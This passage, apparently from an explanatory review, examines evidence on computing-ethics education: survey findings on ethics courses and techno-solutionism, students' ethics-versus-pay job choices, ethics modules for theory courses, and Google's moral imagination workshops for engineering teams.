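| Faith in technical solutions | A large enough dataset can overcome any bias | 0.17 | 0.4 |
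| Valuing ethics training | Software engineers should study social impacts | 0.11 | 0.2 |
| Valuing marginalised people's views | Public software needs input from marginalised groups | 0.08 (not statistically significant) | 0.2 |

Surprisingly, people who had taken an ethics course were more inclined to agree that the right technique can always correct a biased dataset. Padiyath and colleagues call this faith in technical solutions techno-solutionism. It could make an engineer less likely to question a label like the one behind the health-care risk score.

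Padiyath and colleagues suggest that courses may unintentionally teach students to treat ethical problems as technical puzzles. Padiyath, Guzdial and Ericson mention the same risk for ethics taught inside technical courses in their earlier paper. A module that ends with students correcting a model's error rates could well teach them to see ethics this way.

Optimism might explain the results better. People with more faith in technical solutions also tended to believe that workplaces respond to concerns (a correlation of 0.44). Those who had taken a course may have been more hopeful about both technology and employers, perhaps even before the course. A general tendency to agree with survey statements is a less convincing explanation, because faith in technical solutions barely correlated with valuing ethics training or marginalised people's views.

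A higher score for belief in responsive workplaces may not be an improvement either. The engineer who lost his job over flood insurance would presumably give a low score, and he would be right about his own client. Students who expect to be heard may be more willing to speak up, but a course that creates a false expectation leaves them unprepared for a workplace that doesn't respond.

Padiyath and colleagues also asked people with industry experience whether they had encountered ethical concerns at work. Those who valued ethics training more were slightly more likely to say they had (standardised coefficient 0.13). The researchers did not directly compare people who had taken a course with people who had not. If courses helped people notice problems only by making them value ethics training, the effect would be about 0.11 × 0.13, or a negligible 0.014 standard deviations. Courses might help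 in other ways, but this survey provides no evidence that they do.

The survey also cannot show whether modules work better than separate courses, because it recorded only whether people had completed a course on ethics or professionalism. Someone who had taken five modules but no such course would count as having had no ethics teaching.

### Ethics in the search for a job

*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* examines a decision students make for themselves. Its survey had 129 respondents in Canada and the United States, and most of the analysis covers the 90 who were in their final year or had recently graduated. Nearly all had attended universities that taught computing ethics in some form.

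Respondents ranked what mattered to them in a job. Pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, where 1 is the most important. Ethical concerns came last of the six named considerations, at 5.01, behind professional development, work-life balance, location and workplace culture. About 65% of respondents had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

The survey then looked for conflicts between what respondents said and what they did. A respondent who was worried about privacy but had applied to a company with a poor privacy record, for instance, was shown examples of that record and asked whether they already knew about it. Depending on the issue, between 50% and 83% knew at least something. Only 55% said the information made them less likely to apply.

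Their reasons had little to do with failing to see a problem, so more practice in recognising ethical issues would change few of their answers. Some needed any job they could get, and one would "take an internship from Satan" to avoid becoming homeless. Others wanted the salary or a famous name on their CV, or thought somebody else would do the work if they did not. Several said it would depend on the project they joined. They also disagreed about military uses of their work, which did not concern 48% of them and which some considered patriotic.

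There was no comparison group of students who had not been taught ethics, and such students might have cared even less, so it would be wrong to conclude that the teaching had failed. A student can also rank pay first and ethics last and still refuse to work for one particular company, so a low average rank does not mean that ethics had no influence. Choosing an employer is also very different from choosing a model's inputs, and somebody who joins Amazon for the money may be the first person on the team to notice that an input is a proxy for race.

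What courses cover may affect what concerns students. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* cites a review of technology ethics syllabuses in which just over half covered privacy and surveillance, but none covered military uses. Military work was among the issues that worried the job seekers least, although it was the most common concern among the experienced engineers in *It's about power*. The two surveys reached different kinds of people, so the syllabuses are only one possible explanation.

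### Whether the lesson carries over

Universities hope that a student who learns about discrimination in a machine-learning course will also think about ethics in other courses and later at work, an effect psychologists call transfer. Dougherty, who presented *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* in November 2026, wants to extend ethics modules to the most abstract part of the degree, the theory of what computers can and cannot calculate. By 2023, Harvard had modules in every other major area of computer science, but none on the standard material of a theory course.

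One of Dougherty's suggestions uses reductions. In theory courses, a reduction turns one problem into another, so that a method for solving the second also solves the first. Dougherty argues that an employer who adopts a hiring algorithm has in effect reduced hiring to classification. Students would do their usual exercise on reductions, then describe a real system that relies on a reduction and name something the reduction leaves out. This is good practice for recognising problems like the one in the health-care risk score, which reduced medical need to cost.

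Another suggestion is to pause for 10 to 15 minutes after proving Rice's theorem, which rules out any method that can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has a particular non-trivial kind of behaviour. Students would then look for products whose advertising promises exactly that. They would need to distinguish these from tools that work on many programs but not all, or that sometimes give no answer, because the theorem allows those. Dougherty also applies the theorem to software that moderates online posts, but the connection is weak because posts are not programs.

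Dougherty admits to having defended these ideas "by argument rather than by data". Dougherty's open questions include whether students who discuss ethics in a theory course go on to reason ethically in later technical courses. Dougherty calls the idea that they do the deepest claim of the embedded ethics movement, and knows of no test of it for theory courses.

The evaluations at Harvard and Toronto do not test transfer, because students filled in the surveys soon after the modules or reported on their own attitudes. To test it, researchers would have to wait until a later course on a different subject, then give students an ordinary technical task without mentioning ethics, as Boyd did with the shop cameras. The task should also involve a problem the module never covered, because a student who has studied unfair hiring may spot another unfair hiring model but still see nothing wrong with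 the cache.

### Moral imagination workshops at Google

After graduating, engineers can learn about ethics in their own teams. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 70 workshops that Google ran for its engineering teams between 2019 and 2025, with about 1,000 participants. Six of the seven researchers worked or had worked at Google.

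The workshops were meant to develop "moral imagination", the ability to recognise that one's view of a decision is limited and to imagine other views. They were also meant to persuade engineers that the ethical side of a product is part of their job. They therefore addressed both the lack of a prompt to consider ethics and the belief that ethics belongs to another role.

Each workshop took one or two days. Before it began, the facilitators asked someone from the team about its project and wrote a story set in the future, in which the team's technology raised ethical problems. Participants played people with different interests, such as users, regulators or someone trying to misuse the product, and described the technology from that person's point of view. They then discussed whose interests were at stake, what they themselves were responsible for and what they did not know. Finally, they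 wrote specific commitments to investigate or change something, called "Responsibility Objectives", and added them to the team's normal planning documents.

The facilitators expected that ethical considerations would rarely interrupt engineers' ordinary work, so they used the story to create an interruption, much as Gioia's proposed training would have done. But because the story was about the team's product, participants knew roughly where to look, so the role-play cannot show what they would have noticed unprompted at work.

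### Trust in the people teaching ethics

Lange and colleagues use epistemic trust to explain why some workshops engaged engineers and others did not. Epistemic trust is how far engineers regard a workshop, its facilitators and its content as credible, relevant and useful. They divide this trust into five dimensions. They worry that engineers will not believe what ethicists say about engineering, whereas Gogoll's concern is that managers will not believe engineers who talk about ethics.

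| Dimension | What has to be true for the engineers |
|---|---|
| Relevance | The discussion concerns decisions in their own project |
| Inclusivity | Junior staff and people who disagree can speak |
| Agency | They do the ethical thinking themselves and do not just listen |
| Authority | The facilitators know enough about the technology |
| Alignment | Ethics fits the team's goals and continuing work |

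The researchers studied facilitators' notes, workshop materials and interviews, observed ten workshops, and identified 23 ways a workshop could fail. In one of these, engineers discussed an ethical problem willingly but passed responsibility to somebody else. The notes include remarks such as "that's a policy decision" and "legal would need to weigh in". These engineers had volunteered to spend a day or more on ethics and could describe the problem, so they did recognise it. Some may have been right that the legal team should decide.

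Technical mistakes could damage a facilitator's authority. In a workshop for a team that ran a complex network, the lead facilitator described the system incorrectly, and several engineers visibly lost interest. A second facilitator, who knew more about the technology, admitted the mistake and explained why the ethical point still held. The team rejoined the discussion and identified risks in its own system, but facilitators could not always recover from such mistakes. This supports having people who know the technical material teach ethics, as long as they do not also adopt the engineers' assumptions.

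Hierarchy was another obstacle. At one workshop, a senior manager spoke first and presented ethical considerations as justifications for decisions already made. During time set aside for thinking alone, he posted his thoughts in the shared chat. The facilitators began collecting written answers before anybody spoke and invited junior engineers by name to contribute. By the afternoon, the junior engineers were openly challenging the manager's account. They may have thought of their objections during the exercises, or they may equally have held them for months and lacked a safe opportunity to speak. Calling on quiet participants could also backfire, as some gave only reluctant, minimal answers.

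Some workshops went well but had little effect afterwards, which was typical of those that ended in a general discussion. Lange and colleagues found signs that ethics came up again in later project discussions when teams had added objectives to their planning documents. Written commitments may well help, but teams that cared more about ethics were probably also more likely to write them.

In one case the team found the facilitators' plan irrelevant, so the facilitators dropped it and asked which technical challenge was keeping people awake at night. This brought out a conflict between fairness and the need to handle more users. Lange and colleagues write that the team had been "avoiding" this conflict, which suggests that at least some members already knew about it. Here, too, the workshop may have helped people discuss a problem more than notice it.

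### Volunteers and unmeasured results

Lange and colleagues acknowledge that they did not formally measure the workshops' results and followed up with teams only when they could. They describe the failures and their proposed remedies as practitioners' hypotheses and accept that facilitators may have judged their own work too kindly.

Teams also volunteered, so the workshops mostly reached people who were already open to discussing ethics. The problems that arose would probably be at least as common among people whose managers made them attend. The successes are harder to attribute to the workshops, because engineers who returned to an ethical question months later might have done so anyway.

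Google could have tested this fairly easily by letting a random half of the volunteer teams attend straight away and asking the rest to wait six months. Researchers who did not know which teams had attended could then have compared the design documents from those months, counting the effects on users that each team raised and any changes it made as a result.

Making attendance compulsory might reach the teams that need it most, but Lange and colleagues expect engineers to resist anything that looks like an external inspection. Some participants arrived suspicious because of earlier corporate ethics training. One said that "ethics is subjective", and others doubted that academic ethics could apply to computing infrastructure. They became more involved after the facilitators explained that nobody had come to judge them.

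Facilitators gain engineers' trust partly by showing that ethics supports a team's goals, but the team may then consider only the ethical improvements that are also good for the product. Lange and colleagues recognise this risk, and they encouraged teams to ask whether they were solving the right problem and whether to drop some aims altogether. A team that decided its product should not exist would still have to convince managers who had not attended the workshop. The facilitators also worked for the same company as the participants, and the researchers accept that no workshop can resolve a conflict between a company's commercial interests and the public's.
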